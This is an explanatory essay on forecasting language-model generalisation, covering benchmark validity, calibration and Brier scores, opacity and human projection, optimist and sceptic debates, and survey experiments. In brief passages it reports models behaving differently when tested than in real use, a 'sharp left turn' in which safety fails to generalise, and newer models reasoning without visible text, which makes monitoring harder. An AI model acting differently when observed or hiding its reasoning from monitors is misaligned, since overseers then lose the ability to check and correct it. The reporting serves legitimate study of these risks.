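# Forecasting how language models generalise when their behaviour is hard to predict

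## What a forecast of generalisation is and how calibration is measured

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, very large webs of adjustable numbers. Developers train them to predict text and then usually to follow instructions and complete tasks. People who see a model succeed at some tasks have to guess where else it will succeed, and employers, regulators and researchers act on the guess. Such a guess is a forecast of generalisation, which here means success on cases unlike those in the model's training or those people have already seen it handle.

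Generalisation is hard to forecast for two reasons. Language models show opaque behaviour, which means that observers cannot reliably predict what a model will do from its design, its training or its earlier answers. They also show jaggedness, which means that their strengths and weaknesses do not match what humans find easy and hard. Even so, many people forecast rapid generalisation, the view that success in some domains will soon bring success in most others, including open-ended work. Whether or not that forecast is right, people may be more or less certain of it than the evidence justifies.

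### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network a very large amount of text, piece by piece. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The network learns whatever patterns help it predict the text, such as rules of grammar or facts about chemistry, without anyone writing them in.

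The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. A University of New Mexico explainer gives the example of a person who types that work feels overwhelming and asks what to do. A base model treats the message as the start of a document and continues it. The model needs further training to respond as an assistant would.

That further training comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good responses and adjust it to make similar ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded kinds of attempt more frequent. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A task is verifiable if a machine can check its result quickly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*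 (2026), a survey of both methods, reports that pretraining gives a model broad abilities, but that higher accuracy and more reliable reasoning in a particular domain generally depend on the later training.

A model's training history matters to a forecaster. A model may do a task well because learning to predict a vast body of text happened to equip it for the task, or because developers trained it heavily on that kind of task. A user who sees only a good answer cannot tell which, and the two histories support different guesses about how well the model will do related tasks.

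### What a score supports

Most public evidence about language models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a classic benchmark: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Benchmarks for language models usually drop the training part because the models are already trained on general text.

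A benchmark score is an average over the questions that somebody happened to include. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the observed error rate on n questions is the sum of those numbers divided by n. What people want to know is the expected error, the average over all the questions of that kind that anyone might ask. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify moving from the observed figure to the expected one:

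- the evaluation questions are independent of the model, so that, for instance, nobody trained it on them;
- the questions are independent random draws from one population;
- there are enough of them.

Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them are in the training data, weakens the inference because it violates the first condition. When all three conditions hold, the inference is strong. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its true success rate is within about two percentage points of 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This margin applies only to further questions drawn in the same way from the same source.

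A high test score doesn't show how a program will behave on cases unlike those in the test. For example, a program that adds numbers below 1,000 might follow the carrying procedure that children learn at school, or it might hold a table of all one million possible sums. Both programs would score 100% on any test of such additions, however long, but the program with the table would fail completely on four-digit numbers. Language models are neither pure tables nor pure procedures, but their test scores have the same limitation. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe how the field of language processing tested generalisation for decades by splitting one pool of data at random into training and test parts. They warn that a high score on such a split can rest on simple heuristics or memorisation, and so does not imply success in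 a wide range of other situations.

### Four steps away from the tested cases

"Other situations" is a broad category, so it helps to divide it. Suppose a model has scored 90% on multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam for tax advisers.

The smallest step in generalisation is to new questions of the same kind, such as next year's exam from the same examiners. The statistical argument above covers this case if the examiners have not changed their approach and the exam has not leaked into the training data.

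The next kind of change is in wording or format. The same tax question now arrives as a rambling email from a client, with irrelevant details and no list of answers to choose from. A human adviser who knew the answer in the exam would very probably know it here, since the tax law is the same, but for a model that is an assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the assumption requires performance to stay stable across related versions of the problem, and that the evidence for this comes mostly from testing the model on those versions.

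A forecast must generalise further when it covers a new kind of task, such as drafting an appeal against a tax assessment when the exam required no writing. Expecting the model to succeed assumes that the exam measured a broader competence in tax, which drafting also draws on. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure and its tasks represent all the important parts of that phenomenon. For human candidates, long experience links exam results to later work. We cannot simply assume the same link for language models because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka caution, it remains unclear whether anything inside them is comparable to human cognition.

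The last step is to real work with unclear goals. Suppose the owner of a small company asks the model to get the firm's taxes in order. Nobody has said which years matter or how much risk is acceptable, some receipts are missing, and the owner may want something different after seeing the first draft. Much of the work is finding out what the owner wants, and there is no answer key to grade the result against. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how model evaluations fail, uses "predictive validity" for whether a score supports claims about future behaviour and "ecological validity" for whether it supports claims about behaviour in actual use. It adds that a benchmark can give the same score every time it is run and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

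These steps are ordered by how much a forecaster has to assume, but a model can succeed at a later step and fail an earlier one. A jagged model may write an excellent appeal and then get a reworded exam question wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the testing theorist Michael Kane's comparison of an inference to a bridge, where one failed span can undo the inference even if the rest stand. Uncertainty also accumulates across the steps. Suppose doing the company's taxes requires all four kinds of success, and a forecaster is 90% sure of each, given the ones before. The probability of all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Someone who goes straight from the exam score to "90% sure it can do the company's taxes" has accounted for the uncertainty in only one of the four steps.

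### Where else, and when

The forecasts described so far are *reach forecasts*, which predict which untested tasks an existing model will succeed at. Discussions of AI often confuse these with *timing forecasts*, which predict when a model that nobody has built yet will succeed at a given task.

Anyone with access to the model, a set of tasks and a way to grade the results can check a reach forecast now, or within the time the work takes. A timing forecast can only be checked by waiting, because it also depends on future computing power, data, methods, money and regulation, and on whether developers choose to work on the task at all. Reach forecasts often rely on human projection, which is judging a model's likely performance by how hard a task is for people. Timing forecasts often extend a trend, such as the trend in time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes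 at a stated success rate.

The remark "it passed the tax exam, so in two years nobody will need a tax adviser" combines a reach claim, that exam success carries over to practice, with a timing claim about later models and a claim about how quickly clients will change their habits. Each could be true while the others are false.

The distinction between one model's generalisation and progress across models matters most when generalisation appears rapid. If each new model succeeds in several domains where the last one failed, skills may be carrying over between domains, or developers may have gathered examples and built rewards for each domain separately. In the second case, no single model generalised very far, and progress would go roughly as fast as developers could supply training for new kinds of work, with verifiable tasks improving first. If skills do carry over, progress could reach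 domains that nobody had specially trained for. Both explanations fit the successes so far, but they imply different rates of progress on open-ended work, where examples are scarce and automatic rewards are hard to build. Someone can therefore be right to doubt how far today's model generalises and still badly underestimate how soon a later one will do the task.

Either kind of forecast can be scored only if it specifies a task, a test of success, a probability and, for timing, a date. For example, "there is a 70% probability that a publicly available model will pass 80% of this named set of legal drafting tasks by the end of 2028" would score badly if no model did so, whereas "models will soon be good at law" fits almost any outcome.

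### Calibration and the Brier score

One event cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, but the outcomes of many such forecasts can. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the usual example, in which 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability happen in the long run.

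Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a person who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. A good score should therefore also reward telling the wet days from the dry ones. The most common one is the Brier score, after the meteorologist who set it out, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Take each forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

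Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2, double those in common use now.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about language models, gives each a 90% probability, and six come true. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the six successes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the four failures. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, so the score, which is the average, is 0.33. If the forecaster had said 60% each time, the squared error would have been 0.16 for each success and 0.36 for each failure, giving a total of 2.40 and a score of 0.24.

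Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so the confident forecaster did worse than a person with no opinion, and the calibrated one did only slightly better. Most of the difference between a good forecaster and a person with no opinion comes from knowing which predictions deserve more confidence. If the calibrated forecaster had given 80% to five of the events, of which four happened, and 40% to the other five, of which two happened, the calibration would still be perfect and the score would improve to 0.20.

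If a forecaster states the same probability p every time and a fraction q of the events happen, the score equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the penalty for not knowing which events will happen, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.3² = 0.09, and the two add up to 0.33. A forecaster who believes the chance is q gets the best expected score by saying q, since any other number adds a squared penalty. Brier made this point about forecasters who state only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it. Ten predictions at 100%, with six coming true, would score 0.40.

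Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, because anybody can get a low score on a list of near-certainties. Ten events are also a small sample for judging calibration. If ten independent forecasts each had a 90% chance of coming true, six or fewer would do so only about 1.3% of the time, so that result looks like strong evidence of overconfidence. But predictions about language models are seldom independent. All ten may depend on one assumption, such as the next generation of models arriving on schedule, and tend to fail together if it is wrong. Four failures would then be closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

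### Too fast is not the same as overconfident

Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for the forecaster's actual accuracy. The everyday word is broader. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists had studied under that name: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, which the paper calls overprecision. In its model, overestimation depends on where a person's expectations are centred, and overprecision on how narrowly they are spread. The paper is about people's judgments of their own test scores, but the distinction between centre and spread applies directly to forecasts of dates.

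Suppose three forecasters each predict how long it will take before a model can do some task. Each gives a middle estimate and a range meant to contain the answer with 90% probability. A model first does the task after five years.

| Forecaster | Middle estimate | 90% range | Error of the middle estimate | Five years inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 1 to 3 years | too fast | no |
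| B | 10 years | 8 to 13 years | too slow | no |
| C | 2 years | 1 to 9 years | too fast | yes |

A and B made opposite errors about speed, and both gave ranges that were too narrow. C's most likely date was as wrong as A's, but C's range was wide enough to include the actual date. One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, because even well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten. If A's and B's ranges missed half the time over many questions, both would be overconfident, even though B is cautious about AI.

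The same applies to yes-or-no forecasts. A sceptic who gives 5% to each of ten developments, four of which then happen, scores 0.36, slightly worse than the enthusiast with ten predictions at 90% and six successes. A forecast of 5% is more extreme than one of 90% because it is closer to certainty, although "only 5%" sounds modest.

The two errors also have different remedies. A forecaster whose dates are consistently too early should move them later, while an overconfident one should widen the range, usually at both ends. Somebody who reacts to AI hype by moving a narrow range ten years later is just as overconfident as before and is now likely to err in the opposite direction.

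## Why hidden mechanisms make success hard to extrapolate

Reading the code of an adding program shows whether it carries digits or looks up sums in a table, and so whether it will work on larger numbers. The developers of a language model can inspect every number in the network and watch which parts become active as it answers, but they cannot yet turn this into a full description of its method. Forecasters therefore rely on the model's answers, and methods that produce the same answers can perform very differently on new tasks.

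### From opacity to overconfidence

The argument that opacity breeds overconfidence runs as follows:

1. Observers cannot read a model's method from its internals.
2. They therefore guess its method, and how far that method reaches, from the answers they have seen.
3. Those answers fit several methods, so observers fill the gap with the pattern of abilities they know from people.
4. Language models do not follow that pattern closely.
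5. Observers therefore end up more certain than their evidence allows.

Even the companies that build language models cannot test them in every environment they might meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company therefore relies on tests and on observation in narrower settings. It also reports that the models most given to reasoning about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which was surprising because intuition suggested that models would behave better when they knew they were being tested. The tests still had some value, because models that scored better on them also tended to do better in real use.

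The third step describes human projection, a habit that researchers have since measured in experiments. It works well enough when people judge other people. Mitchell observes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that one human skill often predicts similar skills, and that exams written for people contain unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet.

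For the fourth step she describes work by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a better guide to the kind of gap than to its present size. All technologies have strengths and weaknesses, but with AI "we don't know which is which", as the economist Joshua Gans puts it in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*

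These five steps lead to too much certainty, but they don't determine whether the forecast is too optimistic or too dismissive.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong agents solve a hard task 60% of the time and an easy one 99% of the time. Weak agents solve the hard task 2% of the time and the easy one 70% of the time. Before any results, the right forecast for the easy task is the average of 99% and 70%, about 85%.

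The agent then solves the hard task. Strong agents do that thirty times as often as weak ones, so this agent is almost certainly strong:

P(strong, given the hard success) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 97%

The forecast for the easy task becomes 0.968 × 0.99 + 0.032 × 0.70, or about 98%.

The whole rise from 85% to 98% depends on the assumption that hard and easy skills go together. If success on one task is unrelated to success on the other, the hard success carries no information about the easy task and the forecast should stay at 85%. The agent will then fail about 15% of the time where the forecaster expected 2%. The same sums work for other observations:

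| What the forecaster sees | Forecast for | If skills go together | If they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | easy task | 85% | 85% |
| success on the hard task | easy task | 98% | 85% |
| failure on the hard task | easy task | 78% | 85% |
| nothing yet | hard task | 31% | 31% |
| failure on the easy task | hard task | 4% | 31% |

The bottom row shows a sceptic making the same mistake. After seeing a chatbot get a simple sum wrong, the sceptic concludes that it cannot do advanced mathematics, lowering their estimate from 31% to 4% based on a pattern learned from people.

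A forecaster who thinks the two accounts are equally likely should put the chance of success on the easy task at about 91% after the model succeeds on the hard one, halfway between 85% and 98%. The hard success doesn't help show which account is right, because it had a 31% chance under both. Telling them apart requires results from many models on both kinds of task.

The difference grows on long jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten such easy tasks and the agent has just solved the hard one. It gets all ten right about 88% of the time if its skills are correlated, but only about 19% of the time (0.845¹⁰) if each success is independent of the others.

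### The case for rapid generalisation

People who forecast rapid generalisation can accept that models are opaque. They claim that the strong/weak picture is still roughly correct, because one general ability underlies many of a model's skills and grows as developers use more computing power and data.

Language models have developed unexpected skills. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong, eggsyntax (2024) recalls knowing of nobody who had predicted that models trained mainly on English text would translate between languages. As recently as 2020, some in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

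On this view, many failures can be explained without assuming that the model lacks an ability. eggsyntax relays an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that an agent that fails 5% of the time at each step finishes a 15-step task only about 46% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, it finishes 86% of the time. To an outside observer, this modest gain in reliability would look like a new skill.

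In TsviBT and Demski (2025), *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between two people who worry about AI risk, Abram Demski first argued from a trend. OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote at roughly elementary-school level in 2018, GPT-3 at high-school level in 2020 and GPT-4 at undergraduate level in 2023, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. TsviBT replied that the models learn from human writing, which is a good reason for them to stall there. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as stated and offered a better one based on how models are trained. Training on text can take a model about as far as the people who wrote it, and training on people's preferences can take it as far as people can tell good answers from bad. Training on verifiable tasks removes that limit too, because a machine can check answers that no person could have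 produced.

The whole dispute depends on how far that last kind of training carries over to tasks without automatic checks, and Demski relied on "some amount of generalization".

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a possible "sharp left turn". He argued that an AI system's capabilities may suddenly generalise well beyond the domains of its training, while whatever had kept it safe fails to generalise. His main comparison was with human minds, which evolved for survival and reproduction and later proved good enough for physics and engineering. One case is weak support for a forecast, but if Soares is right, a smooth record of past progress gives little warning of such a change, and observers who cannot see inside the system would learn of it from its effects.

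Company leaders have made stronger claims than these arguments support. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called it "extremely clear" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within a couple of years. He expected its abilities to remain uneven across tasks but to be good enough for almost any intellectual task done on a computer. Other forecasters who extrapolate from trends are less sure of the timing. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* projects that current trends will cross human-level performance fairly soon, but lists the speed at which AI might improve AI as one of the biggest unknowns in its model.

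### The case against

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, also a LessWrong post, presents the opposite picture. In this early 2025 post, a model's abilities are separate points scattered across the space of possible problems, and the model can solve only problems at or very near those points. The points lie where the training data contains solutions. Ruthenis argues that models seem to generalise further than that because people have a poor idea of what the data contains. On this account, a model may be able to solve only one of two tasks that look almost identical to a person.

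Ruthenis applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. He expected it to produce tools that work reliably in particular environments but fail elsewhere. He did not expect it to generalise meaningfully beyond domains where results are easy to check. He thought more training examples would make models useful for more tasks without ever giving them the ability that connects those tasks.

According to TsviBT, observers who see a model do something impressive are right to conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they had expected. They should also conclude that the feat takes less general intelligence than they had thought. TsviBT calls this second conclusion the "missing update", a phrase from the earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*.

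In the worked example, the missing update is to the 2% chance that a weak agent solves the hard task. Suppose weak agents actually solve it 30% of the time, perhaps because their training data covers it well. After a success, the probability that the agent is strong is then two thirds instead of 97%, and the forecast for the easy task rises only to 89%. A forecaster who has seen many unimpressive systems solve the hard task no longer has grounds for keeping the 2%.

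TsviBT added a reason to doubt that text contains what a model would need for original work. Mathematicians rarely write down their false starts and discarded ideas, so finished proofs give a network the results of discovery but little of the process. Demski thought that text might still reveal enough of the process, and that training on verifiable tasks could supply more.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to check, where progress has been fastest. When they asked agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to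 repeat the test with newer models.

If people can be good at problems with checkable answers without being good at open-ended ones, there is reason to doubt that tests reveal a single general ability. Psychologists find that people's scores on different intelligence tests correlate, which suggests one underlying factor. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* objects that a test can only contain questions with checkable answers, so the factor may cover only that kind of problem. The objection is fair, but it would take separate measurements of open-ended ability to show that the two abilities differ.

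Ruthenis's scatter of points and eggsyntax's general reasoner lead to different predictions about problems unlike anything in the training data, but eggsyntax acknowledges that there is still no good account of which problems those are. Each side can therefore reinterpret an awkward result. Ruthenis can say that a model succeeded unexpectedly because the solution may have been in the data after all, while eggsyntax can say that a model that failed unexpectedly may have needed only slightly better reliability.

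### Which predictions later results overtook

eggsyntax's post deserves attention because its author was unsure, wrote down probabilities and went back to check. In June 2024 the most persuasive evidence against general reasoning was that models did badly at three things: rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, scheduling trips and meetings, and solving the visual puzzles of a benchmark called ARC-AGI. On the block problems, even the largest models scored almost nothing once researchers disguised the wording. eggsyntax gave 75% to continued improvement on blocks and ARC-AGI as models grew, and 65%, with high uncertainty, to the current approach eventually producing original AI research.

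Four months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better on the block problems in both plain and disguised form. In a review written 18 months after the original post, eggsyntax judged that essentially all of the specific sceptical evidence had stopped applying to the best models within those four months. By the time of that review, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had also passed 85% on the original ARC-AGI, the mark set for the benchmark's grand prize. On the page that collects the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax now gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will match most people on most cognitive tasks. Both figures assume that data and computing power do not run short.

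Some of the 2024 evidence was weak from the start. eggsyntax later noted that the disguised block problems used invented strings of letters that a human reader would have found nearly incomprehensible, and a commenter pointed out many errors in the scheduling study. People had inferred a missing ability from failure on a badly designed test, just as optimists infer too much from a success.

The bear case has a mixed record. Ruthenis expected that AI would not "solve" mathematics, doubted that it would produce major shifts even in easily checked fields, and predicted that reports of models making discoveries on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, which went against those predictions. He had also written that the rest of his forecast might no longer hold if mathematics were solved.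 That condition has been at least partly met, though mathematics as a whole is not finished. But proofs are the standard example of a verifiable task, so these results are consistent with his narrower claim that gains would stay mostly within such domains. The rejected research papers are consistent with it too.

The 2025 debate produced one measurable change of mind, when several weeks of argument lowered Demski's estimate of the chance of self-improving general intelligence by 2029 from around 50% to roughly 30%. Demski had complained that models trying to prove new theorems typically assumed what they set out to prove, and that in newer versions these errors only became harder to spot. The 2026 proofs made that complaint out of date.

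TsviBT predicted that "in the next few years" language models would probably not do insightful science without human help, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or match today's performance with a few hundred or a few thousand times less training data. That period has not ended. The recent proofs weaken the first two predictions but do not refute them, because proving a statement that a person posed is a different task from inventing the concepts that make it interesting.

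### How much researchers can now see inside a model

Better knowledge of the mechanism would remove much of this difficulty. Interpretability researchers seek it by studying how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a plain history of the field. Researchers first hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept, but did not. In 2023 they discovered that combinations of neurons corresponded to concepts, and used smaller AI systems to map the combinations. By 2024 and 2025 they were disappointed with the maps, because different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious passage or to text with no evident connection to religion.

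A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, and two leading teams have changed their priorities. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour and finding its causes.

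Tools that give a partial view of a model's mechanisms have improved. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

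Such a readout gives a forecaster useful evidence about a run that has already happened. If a model solves a hard problem and the tool shows it working through the expected intermediate steps, the model is less likely to have recalled the answer from training data and somewhat more likely to succeed on related tasks. But the tool cannot list the untried tasks on which the same method would work, which is what a forecast of generalisation needs. Lindsey's team includes the basic science of generalisation among its research directions, and wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour.

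Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and observers have used that text as a rough guide to how the models reach their answers. The text may soon become worse evidence, though tools for reading a model's internals may improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

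### Wider forecasts or slower ones

Not being able to see how a model works could be a reason to expect slower progress, or only a reason to be less sure of the pace. TsviBT expected slower progress, arguing that general intelligence probably needs several ideas that nobody has shown to be in place, so forecasters know little about when it will come, and that an uninformed forecast is "smeared out, aka 'long'". Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argued simply for wide margins of error.

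Widening a forecast's range can make early arrival more likely as well as late arrival. Suppose the forecaster who expected some ability in 2 years, with a 90% range of 1 to 3 years, now accepts that opacity makes this range too narrow. The forecaster keeps the middle estimate and widens the range to between 6 months and 8 years. If the new forecast follows a bell curve in which half the middle estimate is as likely as double it, the probability that the ability arrives within 3 years falls from 95% to about 68%. The probability that it arrives within 1 year rises from 5% to about 20%.

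The forecaster who expected the same ability in 10 years, with a range of 8 to 13, can widen that range in the same proportion, to between 2.5 and 40 years. The probability of arrival within 5 years then rises from almost zero to about 20%. TsviBT equated "smeared out" with "long", which was reasonable advice for someone who had given 60% to the next five years, because opacity makes an early date less certain. For someone who had ruled those years out, opacity makes a late date less certain and is a reason to shorten the forecast.

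A wide forecast can still be uneven. TsviBT asked why Demski's probabilities were concentrated before 2030 and dropped sharply afterwards. Demski answered that spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its current rate much beyond that date, and that a failure to get there by then would count against the approach. Outsiders can observe spending and hardware, so this information can shape a forecast even when the model's workings stay hidden.

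Hidden mechanisms also make it harder to rule out new abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (December 2026), warns that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered, and that anyone who confines it to a fixed list of tasks "is reasoning from a bad premise". This is a reason to give more probability to very fast progress, but not to change the middle estimate.

A slower middle estimate needs evidence about the particular kind of work. The rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues report justify a lower forecast of what agents can do in open-ended research today. They are much weaker evidence about next year, because one round of reviews measures current ability but not its rate of change, and eggsyntax's best evidence against general reasoning held for four months. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the test on successive models, which would begin to show the rate.

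## Experiments on how people predict what a model can do

The argument that opacity leads to overconfidence depends on the claim that people assume a model's abilities follow the human pattern when they cannot see how it works. Experimenters can test this by showing people some of a model's answers, asking how likely it is to get another question right, and comparing the forecasts with the model's results.

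### What people conclude from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about what language models can do through the survey site Prolific. Each respondent read a question and estimated the probability that a language model would answer it correctly. The respondent then saw a model's correct or incorrect answer to a different question and could revise that estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in subjects from law to mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning tasks meant to be difficult for models.

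In a pilot that paired questions at random, most people kept their original probability after seeing the answer. Vafa and colleagues therefore call human generalisation "sparse". To collect enough revisions to study, they ran the survey in stages and used BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that seemed likely to change people's predictions, so the final dataset contains many more revisions than random pairs would produce.

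Sparse updating suggests that people generalise between topics they regard as related, rather than concluding from one impressive answer that a model can do everything. However, a model's abilities may not follow human ideas of what is related. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked football players as they swapped positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. In both cases, respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident about the question that the model got wrong.

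Their revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. Wrong answers led to revisions more often than right ones. For random pairs, BERT estimated a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One respondent explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

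### When a better model does worse in use

These habits matter because people decide what to use a model for. On a benchmark, somebody fixes the questions in advance. If p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score of a model f is

Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

In use, people's impressions of the model guide what they ask it. Vafa and colleagues write the resulting shares as h(x|f), so performance in use is

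Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

A better model gets more questions right, which raises t. But people may start asking it for things it cannot do, which changes h.

The paper's example has two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user sees that A is only good for arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing B do multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. B's success rate in use is 67%, compared with 100% for A, even though B can do everything A can and more.

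Whether B is the worse tool depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, A is worth 100 to the user and B is worth 200 − 100c, so B is better when c is less than 1.

Vafa and colleagues prove that even when one model can do everything another can, some pattern of human choices about what to ask each model makes the stronger one do worse, unless one of the two gets everything right or everything wrong. In the proof, the stronger model gets a question it fails and the weaker one gets a question it passes, so the result doesn't show that such reversals are common.

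The researchers compared eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored a person's forecast b against the result y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) as y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b), and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A larger α penalises misplaced trust more, so it represents a more cautious user. The user relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident that it is right, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

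| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

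The reversal is small, though. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people, on average, doubted answers that turned out wrong. Average confidence in those answers works out to about 61% for Alpaca and 62% or 63% for GPT-4. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think of an unnamed model, not the views of people who had used GPT-4. The mechanism is plausible and the direction of the reversal fits it, but the study is weak evidence that the effect is large.

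A smaller test in the same paper bears more directly on how people predict further answers from one they have seen. Respondents made these predictions for high-school chemistry and simple logic puzzles, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced the answer they saw. Their confidence tracked accuracy better when the answers came from people. The test covered only two kinds of question, and its human answers came from 15 people.

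### Human projection in mathematics and parenting advice

Vafa and colleagues describe how people generalise without explaining why. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a theory. People think of an agent as having a single level of ability, and of each task as having a single level of difficulty, so hard successes and easy failures tell them the most, as in the example of strong and weak agents. That works for people. Human projection enters when the observer also judges difficulty by human standards:

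perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. If 90% of people fail a problem and a model fails it 20% of the time, an observer with λ = 0.5 judges it to be as hard for the model as a problem with a 55% failure rate.

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict whether a model would succeed. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for adults recruited online, and it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people for accurate forecasts of ChatGPT's answers, and 222 others for accurate forecasts of a randomly chosen person's answers.

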